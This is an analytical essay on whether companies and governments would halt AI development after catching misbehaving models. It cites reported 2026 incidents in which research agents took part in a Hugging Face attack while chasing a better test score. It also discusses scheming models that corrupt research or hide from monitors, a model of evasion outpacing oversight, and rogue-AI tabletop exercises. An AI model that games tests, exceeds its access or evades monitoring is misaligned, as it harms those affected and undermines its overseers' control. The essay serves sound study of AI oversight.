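Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. One dramatic transcript might convince only the people who were already worried. Sceptical colleagues could say that the model was confused or was acting out something from its training data, and that any system doing millions of tasks will sometimes do something strange. The developer might also be reluctant to give up an extremely useful model when a competitor could be close behind.

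Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* plans for developers who knowingly deploy scheming models. It covers the extreme case where evidence of scheming has no direct value, though it acknowledges that a developer might devote far more resources to the problem.

The events of 2026 contradict the broadest version of this prediction. OpenAI stopped all use of the main research model five days after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it held back other work for weeks. But this model was never meant for release, so giving it up was relatively easy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using, stayed in service although it had also played a smaller part in the attack.

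The August pause is weaker evidence against Shlegeris's view than it first appears. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra's hacking ability had also triggered the company's written rules, and a scheming model without that ability would not have triggered them.

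Sam Altman also said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reports. OpenAI later offered Astra to customers with added safeguards. That may have been reasonable, since misalignment includes much milder faults than scheming, but it shows that OpenAI continued with models it knew were imperfectly aligned.

Nobody has yet caught a model carrying out a deliberate, long-term plan against a company that depends on it. The July agents were trying to get a better test score, so an innocent explanation of the kind Shlegeris imagined was partly correct. His prediction remains plausible for a model that does have such a plan, and the best protection against it coming true is a written rule specifying what evidence would end a model's use.

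### Public and political will

There are good reasons to expect a faster response next time. Companies have shown they can pause, and more than a thousand AI company employees have asked for ways to slow the field. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for slower development and OpenAI delayed its stock market listing. Altman also appeared before the UN Security Council that month.

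Employees give these statements some force. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company's heads of safety systems and of ethics had already left. A company that needs scarce researchers has a commercial reason to listen to them, at least until AI can replace them.

Politicians have begun to respond too. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the early news from Washington surprisingly good, but says it may be too soon to credit the attack for it. Several state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before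 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Voters are also uneasy. An October AP-NORC survey was titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many votes (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

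This concern covers several problems. Candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from existing dangers, such as military AI. Somebody who votes against a data centre may have no view on when a company should stop a training run.

President Trump is the main obstacle in Washington. He has rejected new regulation and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, ABC News reports. His adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down. Trump agreed with Xi in November that some guardrails were necessary, so his position may not be fixed. But a law from the new Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

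Even a willing government might be too slow. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that AI will become able to replace the best human researchers that year. In California, more than a year passed between the veto of an AI safety bill in 2024 and a weaker law taking effect. If the new Congress took as long, a federal law would take effect in 2028.

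Governments have the most authority but are likely to act too slowly. Companies can act within days, but so far they have paused for only a few weeks, and Anthropic's six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Freedman expects the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company.

### Would a visible failure help?

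If shocks prompt action, a company that catches every small failure might remove the pressure for stronger rules. Aviation is the usual comparison, because governments often tightened the rules only after fatal crashes, even when engineers already knew about the fault involved.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a more general worry in *AI Safety*. If an AI system will eventually fail whatever people do, safety measures that prevent early failures let it become more powerful first, so the eventual failure does more damage. The argument holds if failure is inevitable, but it is much weaker if people use the extra time to make failure less likely, or if the first failure that nobody prevents could already be catastrophic.

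Those who favour early detection also reply that a capable scheming model has little reason to cause a visible, survivable accident. It would do better to corrupt research or wait until it could win, so if monitoring is weak, there might be no warning shot, and a problem not caught inside the company would never be caught.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the danger of the failure itself. Suppose that a problem caught privately leads to strong new rules 20% of the time, and a public accident does so 60% of the time. If strong rules cut the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 5%, the public accident reduces that risk by an extra two percentage points:

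(60% − 20%) × (10% − 5%) = 2%

Letting the accident happen would then make sense only if it had less than a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophe, even before counting its victims. The risk might have been that low with the July agents, but it would almost certainly be higher with Agent-4.

The two sides also mean different things by "catching" a model. In May and June only OpenAI staff knew about the agents' behaviour, and little changed. In July outsiders knew, and the company rewrote its rules. In September monitoring caught an agent early, OpenAI disclosed it within days, and training stopped without another large break-in. These events favour early detection, provided that companies must publish what they catch. Publication would raise the 20% in the example towards the 60% without the accident, although a reported near miss will probably never move people as much as a disaster.

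### A model of the race between misbehaviour and detection

In *Dynamical models of AI governability*, the research group EleutherAI tries to calculate whether detection can keep up. It models the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. Some of this labour is cooperative, meaning that it helps people oversee and correct later systems. The rest is uncooperative and tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee. EleutherAI uses the model to examine whether the uncooperative share grows.

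Four quantities matter most:

- Leakage (k) is the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems.
- Relative propagation (r) compares how well uncooperative work reproduces itself with how well cooperative work does. A value of 1 means that they do equally well.
- Coverage (m) is the accumulated stock of monitors, audits, filters and corrections.
- Evasion (e) is the accumulated stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice. It grows when uncooperative systems work on it, and also when automation simply becomes larger and stranger.

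In the model, the observed fraction of misbehaviour is m / (m + e), where m is coverage and e is evasion. If both are 50, people see half of the misbehaviour. If coverage then rises to 75 and evasion to 100, they see only 43%, even though their tools have improved. People also need time to repair what they find, so the fraction they fix, f, is smaller still.

A simplified version shows how the race can tip. Set r to 1, ignore human labour, and assume that catching bad work does not waste it. If c is the cooperative share of current labour and u the uncooperative share, then the uncooperative share of new labour is

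(1 − f) × (k × c + u)

The model starts with an uncooperative share of 5%. If leakage is 6%, about the model's central estimate, and developers have fixed 30% of misbehaviour, the share rises to 0.7 × (0.06 × 0.95 + 0.05), or about 7.5%. If they have fixed 60%, it falls to 4.3%. The share stays at 5% if they have fixed just over 53%.

With central estimates, the full model gives an uncooperative share of about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Halving leakage, roughly tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each bring the share below 10%. Even extremely fast repair leaves it at about 8%, because nobody can fix problems they have not observed. Higher leakage or uncooperative systems that spread more effectively could lead to a complete takeover in the model.

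The time available varies widely. EleutherAI measures it from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. On the central path, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after parity. Among simulated runs that end above 20%, the fastest tenth cross that level at around parity. The model has no single moment when people hand over control, so a committee may have no obvious time to meet.

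Observed misbehaviour gives a useful but incomplete warning. About 35% of the simulated futures end well. That share is 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today, and 29% among those where it is higher. But every future that ends well has an almost identical-looking counterpart that ends badly, so the absence of observed misbehaviour can't prove that things are going well.

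EleutherAI also applied the model to AI 2027, representing Agent-4's arrival as a sudden rise in leakage to 90%. Misbehaviour then became more visible for a while because uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, which supports the scenario's idea that Agent-4 would leave some evidence. Monitoring and repair would each have to become about 30 times as productive to keep the uncooperative share to just over 10%, which makes the scenario's severe slowdown seem less excessive.

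EleutherAI acknowledges that the results depend on many rough guesses. The model treats all misbehaviour as though it reproduced itself, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5%. The model also assumes that monitors never flag good work by mistake. Most importantly for this section, it holds policy fixed, so nobody in it pauses a company or passes a law after seeing the warning. The model can therefore be used to estimate how long people might have to act, but not to predict what they would do in that time.

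### What players do in exercises

Tabletop exercises, such as the 25 or so that informed AI 2027, take into account how people might decide. In RAND's exercise, every group of players wanted to fight back once it knew that rogue AI agents were responsible, but none knew how best to do it.

That willingness is weak evidence about real leaders, because people can behave differently in tests for much the same reasons that AI models can. The players lost no money by acting. They also knew the exercise was about AI, so they had more reason than a busy executive to suspect the AI.

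Scoring can also distort choices. In Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a journalist describes a seemingly impossible side task of getting a selfie with employees of two frontier AI companies. The journalist had already lost points for wrongly flagging another player, and cheated to avoid getting caught. This is better evidence of how people respond to a leaderboard than of how an AI would seek power.

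Players also miss options. In the AI 2027 exercises, nobody had tried any of the three moves that a reader later suggested for Agent-4. Even if 25 games were a random sample of real crises, a move that never appeared in them could have up to about an 11% chance of occurring in the next crisis. Exercises are therefore more useful for finding missing telephone numbers, unclear authority and untested shutdown procedures than for predicting how people or AIs would choose.
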